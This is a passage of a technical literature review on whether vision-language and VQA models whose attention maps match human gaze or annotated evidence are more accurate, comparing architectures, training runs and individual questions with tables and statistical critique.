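Sikarwar and Kreiman (2022), in *On the Efficacy of Co-Attention Transformer Layers in Visual Question Answering*, added a Transformer, ViLBERT, to the comparison. ViLBERT processes the text and the image in two streams, which exchange information through six co-attention layers. Its agreement with the same human maps was 0.434 and its accuracy was 70.9%, so agreement and accuracy rose together across the three architectures. But with only three models, the two rankings would match by chance one time in six.

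Sikarwar and Kreiman's control experiments suggest that much of ViLBERT's agreement with human attention has little to do with understanding the question. When they shuffled the words, so that "What color is the floor?" might become "Is color floor what the?", agreement hardly changed, but accuracy fell from 76.6% to 60.2%. When they paired each image with a question about another image, accuracy fell to 10.8%. Agreement also fell in the later layers, but it was still higher than the two older models' agreement with the correct question, even though one of those models answers 62.1% of questions correctly.

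This is probably because ViLBERT attends to region proposals, the boxes an object detector draws around likely objects. People also look at objects, and many VQA questions are about the most conspicuous ones. Any spread of attention over these boxes will therefore tend to resemble a human attention map, whatever the question.

Sikarwar and Kreiman also varied the number of boxes. Within a single architecture, ViLBERT, accuracy rose from 76.6% with 36 boxes to 79.4% with 72 and 80.8% with 108, and agreement in the later layers rose as well. But extra boxes give the model more information to answer from and also let its attention map follow the relevant objects more closely, so the attention may not have caused the gain in accuracy.

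### Five models in VQA-MHUG

For VQA-MHUG, Sood and colleagues tracked the gaze of 49 people on both questions and images. Each person read a question, then saw the image and answered, with no time limit. The dataset covers 3,990 question-image pairs, with gaze from three people for each. The researchers chose questions that people answer easily but models often get wrong, and balanced them across twelve types of reasoning.

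A test of whether the gaze maps cover the evidence used 300 images masked to show only the regions people had looked at. Two new participants answered 62.4% of the questions about these images correctly, compared with 63.9% for the people who had seen the full images.

The five models were winners or runners-up in the yearly VQA challenge between 2017 and 2020. MFB, BAN, Pythia and one version of MCAN take region features as input, which describe boxes from an object detector. The other version of MCAN takes grid features, which describe the cells of a regular grid. Sood and colleagues trained each model twelve times from different random seeds, kept the nine most accurate runs and averaged their scores. The table gives agreement as a rank correlation, followed by the results of a regression over single questions:

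| Model | Task accuracy | Image agreement | Text agreement | t-value, image | t-value, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCAN, grid features | 70.24% | 0.509 | −0.059 | −8.32 | −4.60 |
| MCAN, region features | 67.24% | 0.602 | −0.042 | 0.21 | −5.50 |
| Pythia | 66.00% | 0.584 | 0.251 | −1.83 | −2.83 |
| BAN | 65.91% | 0.582 | −0.132 | −3.62 | −2.20 |
| MFB | 65.06% | 0.530 | 0.225 | −0.05 | −3.32 |

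The four models with region features rank in the same order by image agreement as by accuracy, which gives a rank correlation of 1. MCAN with grid features has the highest accuracy of the five models and the lowest image agreement. From most to least accurate, the five models rank 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4 in image agreement. The squared rank differences sum to 16 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 20, so the correlation across all five is 1 − (6 × 20)/(5 × 24) = 0. For text agreement, the squared differences sum to 24, which gives a correlation of −0.2.

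Sood and colleagues also report the Jensen-Shannon divergence for each model. The next table shows the correlation with accuracy under both measures. The sign is reversed for the divergence, so a positive value always means more human-like attention in more accurate models.

| Agreement score | All five models | Four models with region features |
|---|---|---|
| Image, rank correlation | 0 | 1 |
| Image, divergence | −0.1 | 0.8 |
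| Text, rank correlation | −0.2 | 0 |
| Text, divergence | −0.6 | −0.2 |

The perfect correlation in the first row depends on the order of Pythia and BAN, which differ by 0.09 percentage points in accuracy and by a statistically insignificant 0.002 in agreement. The zero correlation over all five models is also sensitive to variation between runs. Image agreement varied much more between runs of MCAN with grid features (a standard deviation of 0.026) than between runs of the other models (0.003 or 0.004). If Sood and colleagues had trained each model only once, the grid version would have had higher image agreement than MFB about one time in five, assuming normally distributed runs. That change alone would have raised the correlation from 0 to 0.4.

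The grid version's low agreement probably has more to do with its input than with how well it locates evidence. The researchers drew region-based maps by spreading each box's weight over the box, which gives those maps object outlines that grid-based maps lack. The grid version's agreement is 0.509, only slightly above the 0.473 that a purely central map reaches on these gaze data and well below the human ceiling of 0.769 in VQA-MHUG. Narrowly beating a central map shows little, since a centre prior outscored every trained model in one task of the captioning experiment by Christian and colleagues.

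### Why the regression gives a different answer

Sood and colleagues considered averages over the whole dataset too coarse, so they also fitted an ordinal regression for each model to predict each answer's score from text agreement, image agreement and their product.

Sood and colleagues define the t-values for a one-unit decrease in agreement, so a negative value means that a model was less likely to answer correctly when its attention was less human-like. By this reading, text agreement is a significant predictor in all five models, and image agreement is significant in three (MCAN with grid features, BAN and Pythia). Pythia's result for image agreement is borderline because its t-value, 1.83 in magnitude, passes the 5% threshold only in a one-sided test.

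The model with the least human-like image attention has the strongest relation between image agreement and correct answers. Within every model, text agreement predicts correct answers, but models with higher text agreement are not more accurate. These results are compatible because a comparison across models uses only each model's average agreement, while the relation within a model depends only on how individual questions differ from that average. Adding 0.2 to every agreement score of one model might change its rank among the five, but the same questions would still have its highest scores.

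Design differences between architectures can produce such shifts. MFB and Pythia apply their text attention directly to the features of the question's words. MCAN first passes the words through a stack of Transformer layers, in which each word's vector takes in information from the others. Sood and colleagues used MCAN's weights from after this stack because they found it unclear how the weights inside it relate to the original words. At that point, even an unimportant word's vector may carry information from the whole question, so the model may be able to use that information by putting a large weight on that word. This could explain why both versions of MCAN have slightly negative text agreement and still answer most accurately. MCAN's weights could still be somewhat more human-like on the questions it handles well.

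The relations within models are probably weak, though statistically significant. A t-value measures the strength of the evidence for a relation and grows with the number of questions. If each of the roughly 3,900 questions counts once, a t-value of 8.32 in an ordinary linear regression would correspond to a partial correlation of about 0.13, and the t-values for text to partial correlations between 0.04 and 0.09.

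The product term also makes the coefficient for text agreement harder to interpret. Unless the researchers first subtracted the averages, the coefficient describes questions on which image agreement is zero, whereas the models' averages lie between 0.5 and 0.6.

Sood and colleagues conclude that making text attention more human-like would improve all five models. Their regression does not establish this, because easy questions may produce both more human-like attention and more correct answers. The comparison across models does not support it either, since Pythia has the most human-like text attention but only the third-highest accuracy.

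### Reading, image classification and caption matching

An earlier study by some of the same researchers found a similar split in text. Sood, Tannert and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Attention Models with Human Visual Attention in Machine Reading Comprehension*, recorded the gaze of 23 people who read film plots and answered questions about them. They compared this gaze with the attention of three kinds of model: a CNN, an LSTM and XLNet, a Transformer pretrained on a large body of text. For each of 32 plots, they counted how many of the nine best models of each kind answered correctly and computed the Kullback-Leibler divergence between human and model attention.

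| Model | Task accuracy | Correlation between divergence and number of correct models |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 84.4% | −0.73 |
| CNN | 82.6% | −0.72 |
| XLNet | 91.0% | −0.16 (not significant) |

A low divergence means close agreement, so the negative values again indicate a positive relation. The correlations were calculated across plots, separately for each kind of model. XLNet was the most accurate of the three kinds, and its attention was significantly less human-like than the LSTM's but not significantly different from the CNN's in this respect.

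The design makes the contrast between the correlations look sharper than it is. The researchers selected 16 plots on which most of the CNNs and LSTMs had failed and 16 on which most had succeeded. Leaving out plots of medium difficulty tends to raise the correlations for the CNNs and LSTMs, whose results defined the difficulty. XLNet answered nearly all the questions correctly, so its success hardly varied and agreement had little to predict. The gaze data for the easy plots also came from five new participants, so differences between the groups of readers may have contributed to the strong correlations for the CNN and the LSTM. The study shows that the most accurate model isn't necessarily the most human-like, but it provides little evidence on whether agreement matters less in Transformers.

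*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) reports a far larger comparison, covering 84 networks that classify images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Fel and colleagues compared the networks with people on which parts of an image matter for recognising an object and how those parts are used. They found a systematic trade-off between the networks' accuracy and their alignment with people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a later account of the same work, adds that the trade-off appears in each of the three human datasets.

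The sample is large enough, since with 84 models a correlation of only about 0.21 is significant. The result is harder to apply to VQA, because a classifier receives no question and so always has the same task, and because the study concerns the importance of image features rather than attention weights. The trade-off also seems avoidable. Fel and colleagues developed a training routine, the neural harmonizer, that moves a network's visual strategy towards the human one, and it improved accuracy as well. The decline in alignment therefore probably reflects how developers had raised accuracy, largely through bigger networks and more data.

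In the Utrecht University master's thesis *Do more 'humanlike' vision-language models perform better on grounding challenges?*, Saakashvili (2024) tested four VLMs on VALSE, a benchmark in which a model must tell an image's correct caption from an incorrect one. Online participants did the same task with blurred images and clicked to sharpen the places they wanted to see.

The thesis does not use attention weights. For each model, Saakashvili divided the image into squares, 16 in the example that accompanies *Are more humanlike models also smarter?*, his own summary of the work. He then deleted different combinations of squares and measured how the model's output changed. From these changes the method estimates a Shapley value for each square i:

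φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × (f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S))

S runs over all sets of squares that leave out i, n is the number of squares, and f(S) is the model's output when only the squares in S are visible. The value is the average change in output when square i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the squares. Sixteen squares have 65,536 possible combinations, so the method usually uses a sample of them.

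The models' maps resembled the human maps on average, but the more accurate models did not have more human-like maps, and within each model, human-likeness did not predict success on individual images. The finding across models is weak evidence because four models are too few for any rank correlation to reach significance. The finding within models is more informative, but it concerns Shapley values rather than attention weights. A region can have a large attention weight and a Shapley value near zero if later stages of the model do not use its contribution. The thesis is therefore evidence against the idea that accurate models depend on the same regions as people, but it does not show whether their attention weights resemble human gaze.

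### Visual search without human gaze

Visual search offers another test of the link, because psychologists have studied in detail how people find a target among distractors. In *Human-Like Attention?*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2026) asked 1,250 people and three small multimodal models from Google whether an image contained a solid yellow square or cube. The images held 4 to 256 objects. In the easy conditions, the target was the only yellow object. In the hard ones, it shared its colour with some distractors and its shape with others, so only the combination of colour and shape identified it.

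The same searches were difficult for people and models. Across the 18 combinations of condition and image type (flat or three-dimensional), their error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82. The models' error rates correlated more strongly with the time people needed, at 0.91.

The kinds of error differed, however. When only the surface texture distinguished the target and there were 256 objects, the models in effect defaulted to "absent", missing about half of the targets but almost never reporting one that wasn't there. In another condition they defaulted to "present". People took longer when the target was absent and made fewer errors on those images.

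Zhang and colleagues did not extract attention maps, so their study cannot show whether the models attended to the same places as people. It does show that systems that take in a whole image at once, without eye movements, can succeed and fail in a human-like pattern. A crowded image with similar distractors is probably hard for almost any observer.

*Matched outcomes, divergent gaze* (Kerkouri, Tliba and colleagues, 2026) compared search paths. Its models were foveated, meaning they see sharply only around the point they are looking at, as people do. *Learning Grounded Reasoning from Human Gaze* (Sarch, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) cites the study as evidence that similar performance can come from different strategies.

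The attention of current models still resembles human gaze in some respects. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* examined 2,413 scenes in which the target of a search was missing. When the VLM Qwen was given a search goal, its attention maps correlated at 0.45 with the gaze of people searching and at 0.19 with the gaze of people viewing the scene freely. The goal therefore shifts the model's attention somewhat as it shifts people's gaze. A correlation of 0.45 still leaves about 80% of the variance unexplained, so the search paths could differ considerably.

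### What a handful of models can show

With five models and an observed correlation of zero, an approximate 95% confidence interval runs from −0.9 to 0.9, so the VQA-MHUG comparison is compatible with a strong positive relation, a strong negative one or none. The interval is too narrow because it treats the models as independent, although two of the five are versions of MCAN and four take the same region features as input.

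Comparing more models of the same kind would not remove the confounding, because between 2017 and 2020 developers changed the attention mechanism, the image features and the way models combine text with images.

Comparisons are more informative when the models differ in only one respect. The two versions of MCAN come close, since they differ mainly in their image features. Switching from region to grid features raised accuracy by 3 percentage points but lowered the agreement between the model's image attention and human attention by 0.093. Chen and colleagues ran a cleaner experiment, in which they put four kinds of attention into one VQA model, and the mechanisms ranked similarly on agreement and accuracy.

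MCAN with grid features was the most accurate VQA model in its comparison but had the least human-like image attention. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that high accuracy requires the most human-like attention map, but it cannot show how often more accurate models also have more human-like attention.

The choice of models can reverse the sign of the correlation, as the results of Sarch and colleagues illustrate. They trained versions of the VLM Qwen3-VL-8B to output image coordinates as they reason. Agreement is how much better, in bits on average, a map built from these coordinates predicts where people looked than a uniform map does. The measure does not use the model's internal attention.

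The researchers fine-tuned six versions on different training examples. Some examples followed every human fixation, while others used gaze only as a hint or not at all. Across the six versions, the rank correlation between overall accuracy and agreement was −0.14. The version whose examples explained every fixation had the highest agreement, 1.04 bits, but an accuracy of only 55.9%. The version that used gaze as a hint had an agreement of 0.84 bits and an accuracy of 65.3%.

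Another set contains the original model and six versions with further training, two of which are also in the first set. The correlation across these seven models is 0.88. The original model scores lowest on both measures (55.5% and 0.46 bits), and the two versions trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning score highest (both 68.8%, with 0.99 and 1.15 bits). The reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers and a valid format, and did not use human gaze. The strong correlation therefore comes largely from comparing models at different stages of training. The models behind the weak negative correlation were all at the same stage and differed in how gaze was used.

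## Comparisons across training runs of the same model

Repeated training runs of one architecture differ only in their random seed, so they give the cleanest test of the link between agreement and accuracy. The largest experiment of this kind, with 4,500 small non-multimodal attention models, found a clear positive correlation on two of nine tasks and no clear relation on the others. For VQA models and VLMs, no published study seems to have tested whether attention-map agreement correlates with accuracy across repeated runs.

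### What the seed changes

The seed usually controls the starting values, the order of the training examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units at each training step. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 models in which only one of these varied. Their data were small images and tables of measurements. They found that models with similar accuracy could rely on different input features. They measured this with attribution maps (estimates of how much each feature contributed to the output) rather than attention. On the tabular data, varying the starting values generally led to the largest differences in which features the models relied on.

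Attention weights also vary between runs. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain (2019) trained each text classifier with ten random seeds. The standard deviation of their CNNs' accuracy ranged from 0.2 to 2.7 percentage points across datasets, yet on average 40% to 60% of the most important items differed between seeds. In one example, two runs classified the same text correctly and with high confidence but attended to completely different words. Experiments with 100 seeds showed the same pattern. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) used this kind of variation as a baseline in the dispute over attention as explanation.

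### Bags with known important items

Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022), in *Is Attention Interpretation?*, tested the link on data for which they knew where attention should fall. Each data point is an unordered "bag" of 250 items with one label for the whole bag. The training data include these bag labels but don't mark which items are important. Pathologists' images pose a similar problem, since software cuts a slide into many patches and only a few may show a tumour.

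In the simplest of the three tasks, a bag is positive if it contains at least one important item. The other two tasks have two kinds of important item. A bag is positive in the AND task if it contains both kinds, and in the XOR task if it contains exactly one kind.

Haab and colleagues set each task with three types of data:

- **Gaussian:** each item is a list of four numbers. Unimportant items scatter around (0, 0, 0, 0), and the two important kinds scatter around (1, 1, 1, 1) and (−1, 1, 1, 1), all with a standard deviation of 1.
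- **Digits:** each item is an image of a handwritten digit. The important digits are 3 and, in the AND and XOR tasks, also 9.
- **Cells:** each item is a real cell from a breast tumour, described by measurements of 27 proteins. The important items are one or two types of basal cell, which indicate more dangerous tumours.

The model computes attention much as the early VQA models do, but over items instead of image regions and without a question. A classifier then receives the weighted average of the items. Agreement is the AUROC for using attention weights to separate important from unimportant items in positive bags.

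For each combination of task and data, the researchers searched over layer sizes, learning rates and similar settings. They kept the five configurations with the highest validation accuracy, as someone without item labels would have to do, and trained each of them 100 times. The table gives the rank correlation between validation accuracy and agreement across each configuration's 100 runs, averaged over the five configurations. The last column gives the gap between the highest and lowest agreement among the most accurate tenth of a configuration's runs, for the configuration where that gap was largest.

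| Data | Task | Average agreement | Correlation with accuracy | Largest gap among the most accurate runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | At least one | 0.75 | undefined | 0.74 |
| Gaussian | AND | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Gaussian | XOR | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Digits | At least one | 0.80 | −0.03 | 0.41 |
| Digits | AND | 0.69 | −0.01 | 0.42 |
| Digits | XOR | 0.84 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Cells | At least one | 0.76 | undefined | 0.62 |
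| Cells | AND | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| Cells | XOR | 0.77 | 0.04 | 0.63 |

Attention usually found the important items, since average agreement is above the chance level of 0.5 everywhere. Perfect agreement was impossible on the Gaussian data because the groups overlap. In the simplest task, even an ideal score would reach an AUROC of only about 0.92.

The correlations of 0.50 and 0.65 are substantial, and they come from runs that differ only in the seed. Haab and colleagues did not test why only these two tasks show them. One possible reason is that the Gaussian models were the smallest, with hidden layers of 2 to 8 units compared with 8 to 64 for the digits, so their classifiers may have been less able to make up for poor attention.

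High accuracy did not guarantee good attention on any task. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gap of 0.83 means that one of the most accurate runs on the digit XOR task scored 0.17 or less. In at least 83% of pairs of an important and an unimportant digit, that run gave the unimportant one more weight. A model that could not tell the two groups apart would score around 0.5, so this run must have distinguished them but attended to the wrong one. Poor attention could also be nearly uniform, as in the bad models that Haab and colleagues plotted, where the few items with noticeably different weights were not always important.

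### Why the correlation can vanish

On two tasks, every run reached 100% validation accuracy. The correlation between attention and accuracy is undefined for these tasks because calculating it requires dividing by the standard deviation of accuracy, which is zero. Haab and colleagues record it as 0 by convention. Accuracy cannot help anyone choose a run with good attention here, but the recorded 0 is not evidence that attention and accuracy are unrelated.

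The problem is milder when most runs reach 100% accuracy. Suppose 90 of 100 runs tie at 100%, and the other ten have the ten worst attention maps, ranked in the same order as their accuracy. The rank correlation would be only 0.52, because the 90 tied runs still differ in agreement. With 100 runs, a correlation of about 0.2 is statistically significant, so the near-zero values in the table are much stronger evidence than a zero correlation across five architectures. Some of these values may still be low partly because accuracy had little room to vary.

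A model can reach 100% accuracy with poor attention because of how the bags are made up. In the simplest task, about half the items in a positive bag are important, and a negative bag contains none. If all 250 Gaussian items get equal weight, a positive bag averages about 0.5 on each of the four numbers and a negative bag about 0, with a standard deviation of about 0.07. A classifier can therefore separate the two almost perfectly without selective attention.

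A plain average can work much less well in VQA, because a small piece of evidence contributes very little to an average over a large photograph. Agreement might therefore matter more for accuracy in VQA than in these bags. Haab and colleagues found that their results held when the mix of items changed, except when one group was extremely rare or the bags were very small.

Studies of real pathology slides also found that good classification and well-placed scores do not always occur together. *Beyond accuracy* (2024) compared several models over five repetitions each. In one set of models, the one with the most reliable patch scores had the lowest classification performance. However, this result compares different models, not training runs of the same model, and patch scores are not always attention weights. *ASMIL* (2026) reports that attention over a slide keeps shifting from one pass through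 the training data to the next, so agreement between runs can depend on when training stops as well as on the seed.

### Averaging attention over runs

Because most runs had reasonable attention, Haab and colleagues proposed averaging the attention weights of several models for each bag. They compared single runs with ensembles of 20 runs, drawn from either one configuration or several, and counted a run or ensemble as a bad source of attention maps if its AUROC was 0.65 or lower.

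| Data and task | Bad single runs | Bad ensembles, one configuration | Bad ensembles, several configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, at least one | 5.3% | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gaussian, AND | 69.3% | 32.0% | 15.3% |
| Gaussian, XOR | 42.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Digits, AND | 12.3% | 5.3% | 6.0% |

On the other five tasks, 1.3% to 11.3% of single runs were bad, and none of the ensembles were.

Averaging probably works because a nearly uniform map adds about the same amount to every item, so it hardly changes their order. A few sharp, well-placed maps can then determine the result. Averaging fails when many runs give large weights to the wrong items. This happened persistently with some configurations, and adding more runs of the same configuration did not help. Haab and colleagues suspect that poor agreement between the models is the cause and suggest a majority vote instead of an average.

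An averaged map is useful for finding which items matter in the data, such as which cells are linked to a disease. It is less useful for explaining a particular model's answer, because none of the models used the averaged attention weights.

Madhyastha and Jain instead averaged a single model's parameters over the course of training, which leaves one model with its own attention weights. This reduced the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds by 72% on average and, in one comparison, reduced the divergence between the runs' attention by about 60%. But more consistent attention does not necessarily focus more on the important words, and they could not check this against labels because their text data had none for those words.

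### Three ways to focus wrongly and answer correctly

Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, worked out how training can produce accurate models with misplaced attention. Their task resembles VQA more closely than the bags do, because one small part of the input determines the answer. Each input has m segments. One of them, the foreground segment, belongs to one of several classes, and the rest are background. The correct label is

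L(x₁, …, xₘ) = g\*(xₖ)

where k is the position of the foreground segment and g\* is the true rule for classifying it. The training data contain the inputs and their labels but not k.

The model has two parts. A focus model f scores each segment, and a classifier g receives the average of the segments, weighted by the softmax of their scores.

Agreement is the share of inputs in which the foreground segment has the highest score. With nine segments, random scores would give 11% agreement.

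Pandey and colleagues found three situations in which the model learns to answer perfectly while focusing wrongly on many inputs. They demonstrated each by training on 200 inputs whose nine segments were points in a plane. Accuracy reached 100% every time, but the focus was correct on about 70% of inputs.

**The focus model can score a class below the background.** Suppose all background segments lie at (0, 0) and the foreground segments of classes A, B and C lie at (1, 1), (1, 0) and (1, −2). A focus model that scores segments by their first coordinate would always find the foreground. Training might instead produce one that scores them by five times the sum of their coordinates. Classes A and B then score 10 and 5, above the background's 0, but class C scores −5. For an input of class C, nearly all the weight goes to the background, and the weighted average of the segments is close to (0,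 0). No other class produces that average, so the classifier can learn to answer "C" when it receives only background. The classifier is then always right, although the focus model finds the foreground for only two of the three classes. Pandey and colleagues note that a heatmap from such a model might show a patch of blue sky as the reason for the answer "dog".

**The focus model is too simple.** Suppose each segment is a single number, with background at 0, class A at 1 and class B at −1. A linear focus model can favour high numbers or low ones, but not both. With f(x) = 5x and nine segments, the weighted average is about 0.95 for class A and almost 0 for class B. A classifier with a threshold at 0.5 makes no mistakes, but the focus is correct only for class A. The function f(x) = 5x² would favour both classes over background, but a linear model cannot represent it, so retraining from another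 seed would not help.

**The classifier learns before the focus model does.** Early in training the scores are nearly equal, so each of the nine segments has a weight of about 1/9. In the example with points in a plane, the averages for classes A, B and C would be about (0.11, 0.11), (0.11, 0) and (0.11, −0.22). If the background varies little, a flexible classifier can already tell the classes apart from these averages. Once it does, almost no error is left for the focus model to learn from. The nearly uniform maps of the LSTM captioning models that Christian and colleagues trained may have a similar cause.

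These cases suggest that agreement and accuracy should correlate positively across runs only if the runs differ in focus and the classifier makes more mistakes when the focus is poor. If the focus model is too simple, all runs focus wrongly in much the same way, so agreement varies little. If the classifier can compensate for poor focus, agreement may vary between runs while accuracy stays at 100%.

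Pandey and colleagues also built inputs that were each made of nine small photographs, one of a car, plane or bird and eight of other things. With ordinary softmax attention, the model answered correctly on 95.0% of inputs and focused correctly on 79.8%. Sparsemax, an alternative that can set weights to exactly zero, raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points and correct focus by 11.7.

The ten variants tested combine five attention methods with two places in the network to take the average. Across these variants, the rank correlation between accuracy and correct focus is 0.27, which is not significant. Each variant's figures are averages over two or three runs, so they cannot show whether accuracy and correct focus are related across runs of the same variant.

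### Repeated runs of multimodal models

Neither the bags nor these mosaics combine an image with a written question. Pandey and colleagues examined one multimodal model, which writes captions for photographs. When it named an object, its attention map had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with the box around that object, compared with 0.24 for a random map. The random map is an easy baseline because it put all its weight on 20 of the 196 cells. A uniform map would also beat it. Because they studied only one trained model, they could not test whether this similarity correlates with accuracy across models.

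The closest evidence from VQA is in *VisFIS*, where Ying, Hase and Bansal (2022) trained about 100 versions of UpDn, a VQA model with attention over object boxes, on rendered scenes with exact object locations. Across these versions, the correlation between accuracy and agreement was 0.14, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.33.

That result differs from a test of attention across runs in two ways. First, the researchers calculated agreement from the importance of each box, not from attention weights. They measured importance by replacing all the other boxes with a constant and recording the effect on the output, then correlated these scores with the reference map. Second, the versions differed in training objective as well as seed. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 71.4% and an agreement of 0.29. The most accurate objective gave 72.8% and 0.23, while one that rewarded agreement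 directly gave 72.0% and 0.37. Differences between objectives could hide a relation among runs that differ only in seed.

Ying and colleagues attribute the weak correlation to importance maps that do not always faithfully reflect what the model used. When a map is unfaithful, a poor match with the reference map is weak evidence of whether the answer is right. In versions with low average agreement, about half of the questions with poorly matching maps fell into the least faithful of three categories, compared with only 2% in versions with middling agreement.

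Reich and colleagues trained five VQA models with five seeds each. They counted a question as well grounded if the model kept its answer when given only the relevant objects and changed it when given only irrelevant ones. Across the five UpDn runs, accuracy on ordinary test questions stayed within 0.6 percentage points of its median of 51.4%, and the share of well-grounded questions stayed within 0.9 points of its median of 17.5%. They do not report a correlation across runs, and five runs would be too few for a useful one. Sood and colleagues averaged over nine runs per model in VQA-MHUG and did not report one either.

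Such small differences in accuracy are hard to study because they are partly due to chance. The test set had about 20,000 questions, and if two equally good runs differ in correctness on 15% of them, their accuracies will typically differ by about 0.3 points. If half the variance in accuracy between runs is noise, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.35. A study would need roughly 60 runs to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation.

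Studies of multimodal models rarely come close to that number, and those that repeat training usually report only task scores:

- *Learning More May Not Be Better* (2022) trained models for a range of vision-and-language tasks from ten seeds each. On nine tasks, the best and worst runs differed by more than one percentage point, and the largest difference was 2.4 points.
- *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026) trained VLMs with 7 billion parameters from three seeds, with standard deviations of 0.1 to 1.1 points. A software setting kept the order of the training examples the same in every run, so these figures probably understate the variation.
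- *Qwen-MusicAVQA-7B* (2026), a model that answers questions about music videos, reached 97.3%, 91.6% and 99.1% from three seeds. Most of the difference came from questions that require a comparison, on which one run scored about 76% and another 100%.

Accuracy varied enough between the music model's runs for a correlation to be measurable, but three runs are too few to establish one. *Where To Look?* (2026) repeats its tests of VLMs with up to ten seeds, but the seed changes how the image is corrupted, while the trained model stays the same.

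Researchers usually start a VLM from pretrained parameters, so even 60 fine-tuning runs would share most of what determines their attention. Those runs would show whether differences that arise during fine-tuning affect agreement and accuracy together. Testing differences from pretraining would require repeating pretraining, which takes far more compute.

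## Comparisons across questions within one model

Within a single model, attention tends to fall more on the relevant evidence when the answer is correct, but the relation is weak and depends on the kind of question. Models often attend to the evidence and still answer wrongly. The sharpness of an attention map, regardless of where the attention falls, predicts almost nothing about whether the answer is correct. Differences in question difficulty could also produce much of the relation between attention placement and accuracy.

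### Agreement at each reasoning step

Chen and colleagues scored attention separately for each reasoning step. To answer a question about the bag to the left of the girl in jeans, a viewer can look for the jeans, then the girl, then the bag. A map that covers only the bag matches the last step but not the first.

Their score, AiR-E, works like NSS but averages over a box instead of over the points where people looked:

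AiR-E(B) = (1 / |B|) Σ (A(x) − μ) / σ, summed over x in B

B is the box around a relevant object, A(x) is the attention at pixel x, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of attention over the whole map. When any one of several objects would suffice, the score is the highest among their boxes. When a step involves two groups of objects, as a comparison does, the score is the average of the two groups' highest scores.

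The score is doubtful for objects that are not in the image. If a question is about a red bottle on a table and the image has none, the program uses up to 20 objects in the scene that often appear with bottles. The best of 20 boxes will score fairly well on almost any attention map.

For each type of step, Chen and colleagues computed the Pearson correlation between AiR-E and performance across questions. Performance is the share of people who answered correctly or, for a model, the score it gave to the correct answer. The table shows the results for people and for the VQA model MFB with four kinds of attention. "Soft" attention scores regions with a small network, as the early VQA models did, and "Transformer" attention multiplies queries and keys.

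| Reasoning step | People | Object boxes, soft | Object boxes, Transformer | Grid, soft | Grid, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare objects | 0.329 | −0.096 | 0.050 | 0.064 | 0.077 |
| Query an attribute | 0.282 | 0.370 | 0.370 | 0.219 | 0.165 |
| Verify an attribute | 0.270 | 0.182 | 0.256 | 0.084 | −0.019 |
| Relate objects | 0.210 | 0.045 | 0.038 | −0.013 | 0.037 |
| And | 0.205 | 0.103 | 0.225 | 0.027 | −0.013 |
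| Or | 0.176 | 0.244 | 0.197 | 0.015 | 0.238 |
| Select a category | 0.134 | 0.041 | 0.043 | −0.028 | 0.001 |
| Filter by attribute | 0.051 | 0.131 | 0.121 | −0.084 | −0.033 |

Over the eight steps, the correlations average 0.21 for people, 0.13 and 0.16 for attention over object boxes, and 0.04 and 0.06 for attention over a grid. Even at the highest human value, 0.329, agreement accounts for only about 11% of the variance in performance. In MUTAN, another VQA model, one kind of grid attention had a correlation of −0.208 on filter steps.

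The highest correlation in the table, 0.370, is the model's on query steps, which ask for something like an object's colour. The models answer these steps least accurately, but agreement can still separate good answers from bad ones because a correlation depends on differences between questions, not on the average. Query steps may show the relation most clearly because they have many possible answers. A model that attends to the wrong object can often still guess a yes-or-no answer correctly, but rarely a colour.

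The low values for select and relate steps probably have a different cause. Chen and colleagues found that models attend directly to the objects of the third or fourth step and largely ignore the earlier ones. People follow the order of the steps more closely. In the last of the three seconds, viewers who later answered correctly shifted their gaze to the objects of the later steps, while the others' gaze became less accurate. A model that attends directly to the bag may name its colour without attending to the jeans, so agreement on the early steps matters little for its answer.

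Grid attention rarely focused on the relevant parts of the image. Inside the relevant boxes, MFB's soft grid attention ranged from 0.04 standard deviations below the map's mean to 0.75 above it, depending on the step, while human attention was 2.2 to 4.0 above. Because the model attended well on so few questions, any advantage of good attention would be hard to detect.

Chen and colleagues conclude that grid attention maps do not reflect how models produce answers. The correlations alone don't establish this, because even an accurate heatmap might not correlate with correctness if the model answers from patterns in the questions.

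People also have a statistical advantage in this comparison because their performance is averaged over several viewers, which makes it less noisy than one model's score. Sood and colleagues, whose regressions predict single answers, likewise found relations that were significant but probably weak.

### Attention to the evidence in wrong answers

VLMs often attend to the relevant part of an image even when they answer incorrectly. *Seeing but Not Believing* tested this on VisualCOT, a dataset in which people marked the evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers of several model families, evidence tokens received much more attention than other image tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong.

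In one example, the model refused to answer although its attention was on the evidence. In another, it invented a connection between the brand Logitech and the words "nano receiver", probably because the two often occur together in its training text.

The paper describes such models as perceiving the evidence but failing to use it. High attention to a region does not establish that the model perceived the evidence there, because the region's vector may lack the detail needed to read a small digit. The finding is also compatible with a positive relation between attention and correctness. Evidence can receive more attention than the background for both correct and incorrect answers, and still receive more for the correct ones.

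*R³Sieve* (2026) applies an explicit criterion to each question in V\*, the benchmark about small objects. It reads attention at the last token of the prompt and keeps the 10% of image cells with the most attention in each layer. A target counts as covered if all of these conditions hold:

- The selected cells cover at least half of its box.
- The attention inside the box is at least twice as dense as the image average.
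- The image as a whole receives at least 1% of all attention.

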